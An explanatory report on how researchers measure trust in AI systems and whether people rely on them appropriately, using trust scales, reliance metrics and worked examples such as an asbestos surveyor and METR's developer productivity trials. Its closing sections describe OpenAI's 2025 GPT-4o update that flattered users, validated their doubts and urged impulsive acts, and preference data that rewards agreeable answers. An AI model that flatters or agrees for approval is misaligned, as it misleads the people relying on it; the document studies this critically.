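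Trust scales are the nearest common equivalent to asking people whether they think a system is valid and reliable. The most widely used one has twelve items. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate seven statements that express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five that express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. The researchers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated in their data.

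Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people in the US. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and the AI worked properly in one and failed in the other. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it didn't, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81 respectively.

The scale therefore detects large differences, but almost any question about trust would have detected an error as obvious as the failing chatbot's claim that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The garage chain would need to know whether the scale can distinguish a program that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time. This difference is much harder to notice from a few cases.

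Scharowski and colleagues also found that the answers did not fit a single scale from distrust to trust. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fit better, but still missed one of their criteria. The measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, was 0.157 with one score and 0.103 with two. They recommend reporting two scores. A mechanic might have good reasons for both trust and distrust if the program is very good on brakes and very bad on wiring, and a single average would hide this.

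The two groups may instead reflect wording, since all five distrust items are negatively worded and people may respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. Scharowski and colleagues' strongest evidence against this is that positive feelings correlated moderately with trust but only weakly with distrust. This suggests that the two scores differ in more than wording, though it doesn't rule out some effect of wording.

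Researchers often change the items, too. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter this scale, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They made a similar change themselves, using "the AI". People may react differently to the new term, so researchers ought to test the altered version again, but they rarely do.

How well trust scores predict behaviour depends on what researchers count as behaviour. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 540 people across two studies only read short descriptions of AI systems, then reported their trust and their intentions to follow the systems' recommendations in the same survey. Statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in those intentions. When Kopka and colleagues compared trust with participants' reliance on health advice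 they had received, the correlation was 0.37, so trust accounted for only about 14% of the variation (0.37²). The studies differ in other ways, but a garage that wants to know whether its mechanics follow the program should observe what they do.

The same work on the twelve-item scale produced a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly, and Kopka and colleagues offer a four-item version of their own scale. These shorter versions would suit a busy garage better, although they can cover less.

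Researchers have also written scales specifically for language models. De Duro (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, tested one on 1,000 people in the US and removed two redundant items, leaving six. *Talk2AI* used an Italian translation of this scale. One item combines two questions, whether people feel at ease with language models and whether they freely share ideas with them, and neither is about whether the model's answers are right. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) presents a questionnaire for people who turn to language models for emotional support. One of its seven parts is on perceived bias. A more specialised scale can have more relevant questions, but results from different scales are harder to compare.

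### Questionnaires about explanations

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. A mechanic who has completely misunderstood the program can therefore give the highest ratings, and the questionnaire will still have measured her satisfaction correctly.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used a recent version with eight items, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some cover whether the explanations seem complete, contain enough detail and are useful for the user's goals. Two others cover whether the explanations show how accurate the model is and whether they let the user judge when to trust it. Researchers could check the answers to these two by asking users to estimate the accuracy or by giving them some wrong outputs.

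The original evidence for the scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people, mostly AI researchers, whether each item was essential, useful or unnecessary, and counted both "essential" and "useful" in the item's favour. The average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 depending on the raters' background, and the guideline they cite requires at least 0.50. Alpha was 0.86. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of things such as cruise control. The good ones scored higher, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p < .08). The bad explanations were also short, partly irrelevant and sometimes false, so this was an easy test. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but eight volunteers are too few to establish this.

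*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which found that satisfaction ratings are more useful from experts than from laypeople, whose satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation.

The System Causability Scale measures causability, which *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) defines as how far an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding effectively, efficiently and to the user's satisfaction. The user rates ten statements, such as "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. As an illustration, one doctor's ratings of a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease added up to 43, giving a score of 0.86.

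That set of ratings was the only test in the original paper. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 user studies, nonetheless call the scale validated and recommend it as a model for others. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) is more cautious, noting that the scale's design favoured brevity over absolute validity. The cautious view fits the original evidence better. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, have since done some of the missing validation work for an Italian version. They translated the items into Italian and back, calculated their relevance, and interviewed representative users to check the wording.

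Scores on the causability scale are easy to misread. Someone who strongly disagrees with all ten statements still scores 0.2, and someone who is neutral on all of them scores 0.6. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average score. In Holzinger and colleagues' paper, 68 is the average for the System Usability Scale, an older questionnaire that inspired the causability scale. The older scale runs from 0 to 100 and a neutral person scores 50, so its average can't be used for the causability scale.

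Some of the statements also fit one setting better than another. *APOLLO* used the scale for its email warnings and kept the item about needing more references, with "medical guidelines" as an example, though these don't help users decide whether an email is fake. The first item is about whether the data included all the relevant known causal factors, which a doctor might be able to judge but most email users could not.

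### Who answers, and who has left

Even a well-tested questionnaire will give misleading results if the wrong people fill it in. Suppose 100 mechanics start using the program, and 40 give up within a month because it keeps recommending the wrong parts. Head office surveys the remaining 60, and 54 of them (90%) call it reliable. If none of the 40 who left would have agreed, the figure for everyone who tried the program is 54%. To get a fair answer, head office has to find the people who stopped and ask them why.

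De Duro found that people with no direct experience of language models trusted them less than users did. Experience may increase trust, or people who already trust these systems may be more likely to try them. Either way, a survey of users alone would overestimate how much the wider public trusts language models.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from an even more selective group, because users choose which answers to rate. Suppose the program gives 1,000 recommendations and mechanics like 800 of them. They rate 2% of the ones they like and 10% of the ones they dislike. The program receives 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive, although mechanics liked 80% of the recommendations. If satisfied mechanics were the ones who clicked more, the ratings would be too positive instead. Collecting more ratings would not correct the error, because the same people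 would still be missing.

Head office could instead choose 50 recommendations at random and, after the repairs, ask the mechanics who received them what happened. This would give fewer answers than the buttons do, but it would be much easier to say whom they represent. Head office should also report how many of the mechanics replied, because if only 10% do, the sample is again mostly self-selected.

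Under Measure 2.2, NIST suggests that organisations compare the people they expected to use a system with those who actually use it, and examine results for separate groups. Both require a record of who answered. Zhang and colleagues found that studies often leave out participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI. For the garage, the most useful details would probably be the mechanic's years of experience, the kind of car and how often the mechanic uses the program.

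### Coding interviews and checking agreement

Researchers usually analyse interviews and written comments by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages. They read some of the transcripts and draft a list of codes, each with a definition and an example. For instance, the code "wrong part" might apply whenever a mechanic describes a recommendation that didn't fix the fault, but not when she only suspects it wouldn't have. Two people then code the same passages separately, compare their results and rewrite any definitions that caused disagreement.

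Simple agreement can make the coding look better than it is. Suppose two coders go through 100 comments. Both apply "wrong part" to 20 of them, neither applies it to 60, and each applies it to 10 that the other leaves out. They agree on 80%. But each used the code for 30% of the comments, so if they had assigned it at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

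κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The coders' agreement improved on chance by about half as much as it could have, which suggests that the definition needs work. Researchers should report the agreement measured before the coders discussed their differences, because afterwards the coders can agree perfectly just because one gave way to the other.

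A high kappa, like a high alpha, shows that results are consistent, not that they are correct. If a mechanic says the program "never gives me any trouble", both coders may label this as praise for reliability, when a follow-up question might have revealed that he had stopped using it.

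## Measuring whether users accept the right recommendations

Interviews and questionnaires record what users think of a system. Finding out whether users accept its right recommendations and reject its wrong ones requires comparing their decisions with the right answers.

Suppose a surveyor checks 100 ceiling tiles and pipe coverings in old buildings for asbestos. For each one, she first writes down "asbestos" or "no asbestos". A program then classifies a photograph of it, and she makes her final decision. A laboratory later tests a sample from each.

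| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Her first answer right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Her first answer wrong** | 20 | 10 |

Since there are only two possible answers, she and the program give the same answer when both are wrong as well as when both are right. They agree on 70 samples in total, and she keeps her answer on all of them. She switches to the program's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the program is right, and keeps her own in 4 of the 10 where only she is right.

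She ends up with 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 right answers. This is better than the 70 she got alone but slightly worse than the program's 80. If she had chosen correctly every time they disagreed, she would have got 90.

### Agreement and changes of mind

*Knowing About Knowing* gives formulas for two common measures of how often a user goes along with the system. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's answer. The surveyor's is 91%, because she matches the program on the 70 samples where they agreed from the start and the 21 where she switched. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. Hers is 21 out of 30, or 70%.

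Both measures are easy to collect because nobody needs to know the right answers, but for the same reason they can't show whether she switched in the right cases. Surveyors with identical fractions can perform very differently, like the two hospital wards with the same override rate. With the same first answers and 21 switches, she could have got anywhere from 71 to 89 samples right.

For numerical recommendations, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far the user moved from her first answer divided by how far the advice was from that answer. If she first estimates 40 square metres of asbestos board, the program estimates 60 and she settles on 55, the weight is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. This measure has the same weakness, because the weight would be 0.75 whether the true area was 40 or 60.

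### Three views of the same decision

For their April 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis went through 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. They class ten of the studies under the traditional view, ten under the appropriateness view and two under the dominance view.

The traditional view compares the system's advice with the final decision and ignores what the user initially thought. The appropriateness view counts only cases in which the user and the system initially disagreed. The dominance view includes every case and classifies the system's influence as beneficial or detrimental. The table applies all three to the surveyor's decisions.

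| First answer | Program | Final answer | Samples | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
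| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

"Beneficial overreliance" is a confusing label, since overreliance usually means accepting a wrong recommendation. In the dominance view, overreliance means following the system against one's own first answer, which may turn out well.

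The surveyor accepted the program's advice on 16 of the 20 samples where it was wrong, so under the traditional view her overreliance is 80%. She rejected it on 5 of the 80 samples where it was right, so her underreliance is about 6%.

The views differ most over the ten samples on which she and the program made the same mistake. The traditional view counts all ten as overreliance, even though she would have been wrong without the program. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the appropriateness view in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* partly for this reason. They argue that it makes a major ethical difference whether a system led somebody into a mistake or only confirmed one she had already made.

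That is a good reason to separate the two kinds of case, but not to ignore either. The program's agreement may have stopped the surveyor from checking again, and the builders will be exposed to the same dust in both cases.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriateness with two figures. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right, and is the share of them that she ended up getting right. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where she began right and the AI was wrong, and is also the share that she ended up getting right. For the surveyor:

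relative AI reliance = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75

relative self-reliance = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40

Someone who always follows the program scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse, so a user who exercises no judgement can still get a perfect score on one measure. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports an experiment with 126 people in which explanations shown with confidence scores raised relative self-reliance in an image classification task but lowered relative AI reliance.

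Adding the two figures gives a rough test of whether a user can tell good advice from bad. If the surveyor had switched at random, her total would have been about 1 however often she switched. Switching in 70% of disagreements, for example, would have given scores of about 0.70 and 0.30. Her total is 1.15, which is a little better than chance, but with only 30 disagreements this could easily be luck.

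This test changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with or without highlighted words as an explanation.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.296 | 0.719 | 1.015 |
| Advice and explanation | 0.389 | 0.695 | 1.084 |

Schemmer and colleagues conclude from the relative self-reliance of 0.719 that people given only the advice could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But these people switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28%, so they hardly distinguished between the two and mostly stuck to their first answers. The explanations may have helped somewhat, since they raised relative AI reliance by 9 points (p = .05) without significantly lowering relative self-reliance.

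The two figures also don't show whether the user and the system do well together. Schemmer and colleagues say that people achieve appropriate reliance only if they do better with the AI than either would alone. The surveyor does worse than the program alone, because she corrects 4 of its mistakes but rejects its right answer 5 times. Suppose she had been the only one right on 20 samples instead of 10, and she and the program had never both been wrong. With the same 0.75 and 0.40, she would have corrected 8 mistakes and still rejected only 5 right answers. She would have got 83 samples right, against 80 for either alone.

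"Overreliance" can refer to quite different measures, even within one paper. The main text of Raees and Papangelis's review defines it as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in the appendix counts only the cases where users changed a right first answer to a wrong one, and divides them by all initial disagreements between the user and the AI.

| How overreliance is calculated | Surveyor's result |
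|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Right first answers given up ÷ right first answers that wrong advice contradicted | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Right first answers given up ÷ all initial disagreements | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% |

A manager who compares 20% from one study with 80% from another may therefore be comparing identical behaviour.

### Higher accuracy without better judgement

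Sixteen of the 22 studies report the accuracy of final decisions, but when the system is usually right, people can raise their accuracy just by following its advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars on a German website were reasonably priced or overpriced. Everyone saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, some saw explanations, and some saw both.

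| Shown | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

The fuller display raised accuracy by about 5 points. It raised acceptance of right advice by 9.6 points and of wrong advice by 8.4, so people became more willing to accept any advice but hardly better at telling good from bad. Accepting all of it would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%. Across the experiment, about two-thirds of the verdicts that people overrode were right.

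The separate verdicts increased acceptance only when they agreed. Mishra and colleagues treat this agreement as a persuasive cue, because they chose the cars so that the model was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. In ordinary use, agreement between two kinds of evidence often suggests that an answer is right, so participants may have been following a sensible habit that the study was designed to make useless.

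### Comparing users with the best possible decisions

The surveyor's results seem contradictory. She would have got one more sample right if she had always followed the program, which suggests that she relies on it too little. But she made 16 of her 21 mistakes by accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she relies on it too much.

Guo, Hullman and colleagues found the same contradiction in published research. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, they argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses following the system too often or too rarely with following it in the wrong cases. They separate the two problems by comparing the user with an imaginary, ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the user's first answer and the system's advice. The ideal decision-maker knows from this information how likely each answer is to be right, and picks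 the one more likely to be right.

Suppose the ideal surveyor could always tell from what she sees which answer was right. She would follow the program in 20 of the 30 disagreements and get 90 samples right. If she had to follow it 21 times, as the real surveyor did, she would accept one wrong answer and get 89 right. The real surveyor got 79, so she lost 1 point by following the program slightly too often and 10 by following it on the wrong samples.

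But no surveyor may be able to reach 90, because two pipe coverings can look exactly alike when only one contains asbestos. Suppose the only useful clue is the material. Half of the 30 disagreements are about tiles, where the program is right in 14 of 15 cases, and half are about pipe coverings, where it is right in 6 of 15. The surveyor's best policy is to follow the program on tiles and her own judgement on pipe coverings, which gives 14 + 9 = 23 right answers in the disagreements and 83 overall. If she had to follow the program 21 times, she would also follow it on six pipe coverings chosen at random, and could expect 81.8 right answers overall.

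| Right answers out of 100 | Every case can be told apart | Only the material helps |
|---|---|---|
| Better party alone | 80 | 80 |
| Ideal surveyor | 90 | 83 |
| Ideal surveyor who follows 21 times | 89 | 81.8 |
| Real surveyor | 79 | 79 |
| Lost by following too often | 1 | 1.2 |
| Lost by following in the wrong cases | 10 | 2.8 |

To compare studies, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most the ideal decision-maker could gain over the better party alone. That is 10 points in the first column and 3 in the second, so the choice of column matters. They mainly used a method like the first, which gives an upper limit on what anyone could achieve. They checked their conclusions with a coarser method, closer to the second, and report that the conclusions held.

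The researchers applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had failed because people relied on the system too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance much less than misjudging which of its answers to accept. If so, a general warning to be more sceptical would have done little good, because people needed help to see which answers to doubt.

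In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. An experiment like that can't reveal much about whether people and AI systems do better together.

The framework can also give some mistakes more weight than others. If the surveyor misses asbestos, builders may breathe it in. If she reports asbestos that isn't there, the owner pays for a needless removal. A surveyor with 79 right answers may therefore do less harm than one with 83, but counts of right and wrong decisions wouldn't show this.

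The framework allows only a choice between the user's first answer and the system's. This suits yes-or-no questions, but someone estimating the area of asbestos board may settle on a figure between the two. Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### A study, step by step

Suppose the surveyor's firm wants to know whether to pay for a version of the program that explains its verdicts. It could find out as follows.

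The study should test the real program on surveyors doing their usual work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system. Someone who has never seen a pipe covering may follow the program because he has no opinion of his own, so we learn little from him about how a surveyor with ten years' experience would respond.

Next, the firm needs to know the right answers. It should pick materials at random from the buildings it inspects and have the laboratory test all of them, including those that look harmless. Using its old laboratory reports would be cheaper, but they cover only materials that somebody already suspected. Where no test exists, a panel of experts usually decides the right answers instead. Mishra and colleagues used three car experts, who did not see the model's verdicts. With this method, a program that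 is right when the experts are wrong is scored as wrong.

In a study, the program should also be wrong about as often as it is in normal use. Schemmer and colleagues' system was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw. This provides plenty of wrong advice to study, but people adjust their reliance to how accurate a system seems, so they may behave differently with a system that is wrong only once in seven reviews.

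A study with a realistic error rate needs to be larger. If other surveyors are like the one in the example, each will be right at first and then receive wrong advice on only about 5 of 50 samples. That is far too few to judge one person's relative self-reliance, though 60 surveyors would provide about 300 such cases. Small improvements are also hard to detect. Even with 240 people making 16 decisions each, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only average effects of at least 3.7 points. The effect they observed from the separate verdicts was 2.2 points (p = .074).

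Surveyors should write down a first answer before they see the program's. Mishra and colleagues didn't collect first answers, so we can't tell how many of the accepted verdicts matched what people already thought. But asking for a first answer may change how people use the advice. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the system's came closer to relying on it the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. If surveyors won't write down a first answer in normal use, the firm should also test a group that sees the program's verdict at once, and compare the two groups' final accuracy.

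The firm can then randomly assign surveyors to see the verdict alone or the verdict with an explanation. Within each group, a random half should get the laboratory result after each decision, because explanations may help only people who learn the right answers. Everyone should finish with a set of new samples without getting the results. If feedback has taught surveyors which explanations to distrust, they should do better on this last set too. The firm should choose its analysis before collecting data, so that it can't pick whichever of the many reliance measures makes the new version look best.

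The firm should wait until after the last sample to ask the surveyors what they think, because asking earlier might make them more careful than usual. It could give them a short trust questionnaire and ask each surveyor how many of her final decisions she thinks were right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures self-assessment by subtracting the true number from this estimate. If the surveyor in the example guesses 90, she has overestimated herself by 11.

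Users' answers about how much they rely on an AI system add to the record of their decisions but can't replace it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice. Self-reports therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed advice, and this measure counted right and wrong advice together.

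### Signs of overreliance in behaviour logs

All these measures require right answers, which many tasks don't have. A survey report, for example, may have several good but quite different summaries, and no laboratory test can identify the best one. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to develop reliance measures for generative AI, whose output often has no single right answer.

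One possible substitute is to look for careless work habits. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people use a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured overreliance by how much those errors affected the work people handed in. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, pauses of three seconds or more, and switches to other windows.

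Liu and colleagues grouped similar stretches of activity and found five patterns linked to overreliance. People who relied too much on the chatbot tended to skip the task instructions, copy whole sections at once and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted its error. People who relied on it less read the task carefully at the start, moved around the page more precisely and often edited what they had pasted.

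These patterns are plausible, but the experiment may have encouraged some of them. Participants had a time limit, instructions to use the chatbot, and tasks designed to require it. Most were probably students, since they were recruited at two universities and their average age was 22. Someone writing a report at work, with her name on it and a week to finish, might copy less or check more.

The logs also aren't enough to identify overreliance. Liu and colleagues could link copying to overreliance only because they knew where the errors were. Copying a right answer is efficient, and a person who rejects good advice may look careful in a log. An organisation that wants to use such signs should first test them on its own staff, using tasks with known answers. It should then treat them as a reason to check somebody's work, not as proof that the work is bad. Staff will also soon learn to scroll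 slowly if managers reward it.

A log also records only what happens on the screen. The surveyor may spend five minutes on a ladder examining the tile, then accept the program's verdict within two seconds of seeing it.

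## When users' opinions and the facts disagree

Suppose a home-care agency uses a program to plan its carers' rounds. Every morning the program recommends which clients each carer should visit and in what order, and the carer can change the order. In a survey, 85% of the carers rate the rounds as good. But the agency's phone log, which records when carers arrive, shows that a third of visits start more than half an hour late.

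If the manager sides with the carers, she is assuming that they know the conditions they work in, notice when a round is bad, report what they notice, and base their reports on whether the round was right for the clients, not whether it was pleasant to work. If all four assumptions are true, high approval is good evidence of good rounds, because carers would have complained about bad ones. If any of them is false, carers may approve of bad rounds.

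### What users know about their own work

Carers have information the program lacks, for example, that one client's lift is broken and another takes ten minutes to reach the door. But a carer sees only the round she worked. To judge whether the program improved it, she has to imagine how the same day would have gone without the program.

Software developers can misjudge whether AI saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI tools for. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they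 believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

These developers knew their work well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. The developers also recorded the actual times themselves, so the same people held the mistaken belief and supplied the figures that contradicted it. They could record how long a task took, but nobody did the same task both with and without AI. The manager of the care agency will therefore probably learn more by asking carers when they arrived than by asking whether the program saves time.

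Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown itself, because the projects were large and mature, with strict standards. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 96 Google engineers, who completed a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error.

### METR's later results

A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

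METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers' opinions of AI affected which developers and tasks it could measure. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers.

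METR now thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, so the 19% slowdown shouldn't be treated as a current result. But the follow-up doesn't show that developers have become better at judging the effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which is some evidence that their opinions are informative.

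People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (67% less time). Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question, perhaps because AI also leads people to do quick tasks that matter less. The survey and the experiment covered different people and tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much people exaggerate. Still, METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

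### Whether users notice errors

An experiment that predates current chatbots found that people can prefer the kind of help that makes them miss more errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were right for three-quarters of the plates. It explained half of its recommendations by showing four similar plates and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

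The researchers also ran a version with a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. Participants saw the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. The prediction test for mechanics is a task of this kind. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* reports these results:

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
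| Preferred in the real task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions in the real task, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions in the real task, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the real task, most people preferred the list of ingredients, trusted it more and found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they made the correct decision 15 percentage points less often with the list than with similar plates (p = .01), a drawback their preferences didn't reflect. Overall accuracy was about the same with both explanations. If we take the list's small advantage when the AI was right at face value, the list would even lead to more correct decisions with an AI that was right more than about 83% of the time.

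Results on the proxy task were a poor guide to results on the real one. People preferred a different explanation in each task, and their predictions in the proxy task were about equally accurate with both explanations, even for plates where the explanation was faulty (40% and 41%). A mechanic who can predict what her program will recommend may therefore still fail to catch its mistakes.

People's preferences also seem to have depended on how the researchers asked. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking made the participants pay more attention to the explanations. With only 11 people this is a guess, but it is a reason for organisations to collect opinions during normal work as well as in interviews.

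### Whether users report what they notice

Some users who notice a fault change how they use the system instead of complaining. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what users write about chatbot flattery, found that some who felt manipulated stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If they never told the developer why, the developer would receive fewer complaints and might conclude that the problem was going away.

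The carers may have other reasons to keep quiet, such as a short contract. People also choose what to rate, and METR's follow-up shows that this self-selection can hide enthusiasm as well as discontent.

### Whether users are reporting errors or displeasure

A carer may like her round because it ends at three, but the manager can't tell from that whether the clients got their medicine on time. Similarly, chatbot users may approve of an answer because it flatters them. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy.

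On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user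 feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI didn't report a test that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

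Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product among real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem that weekend.

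### Training on users' ratings

Developers can train on ratings without this result, but they probably need other measures too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model (a program that scores answers) that learned to predict when users would give a "love" reaction. Over ten past updates, its predictions correlated closely (0.95) with the rate of such reactions among live users. But it mainly captured positive tone, so the researchers recommend combining it with separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety.

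Many developers instead train models on people's choices between two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flaws in those choices can teach a model to put agreement before correctness. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three public collections of such choices to check how much people favor agreeable answers.

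They counted how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, the preferred answer agreed more in 28.4% of pairs and less in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Collection | All claims | True factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
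|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest and partly justified, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. The 23.4 in the last column is more worrying. When Chatbot Arena's users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as blaming someone unfairly for a quarrel, voters clearly favoured answers that supported it. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, participants slightly favoured answers that didn't support such claims. The results therefore depend a lot on whom developers ask and what they ask about. A language model graded the answers for this study, but it agreed with human graders about 92% of the time.

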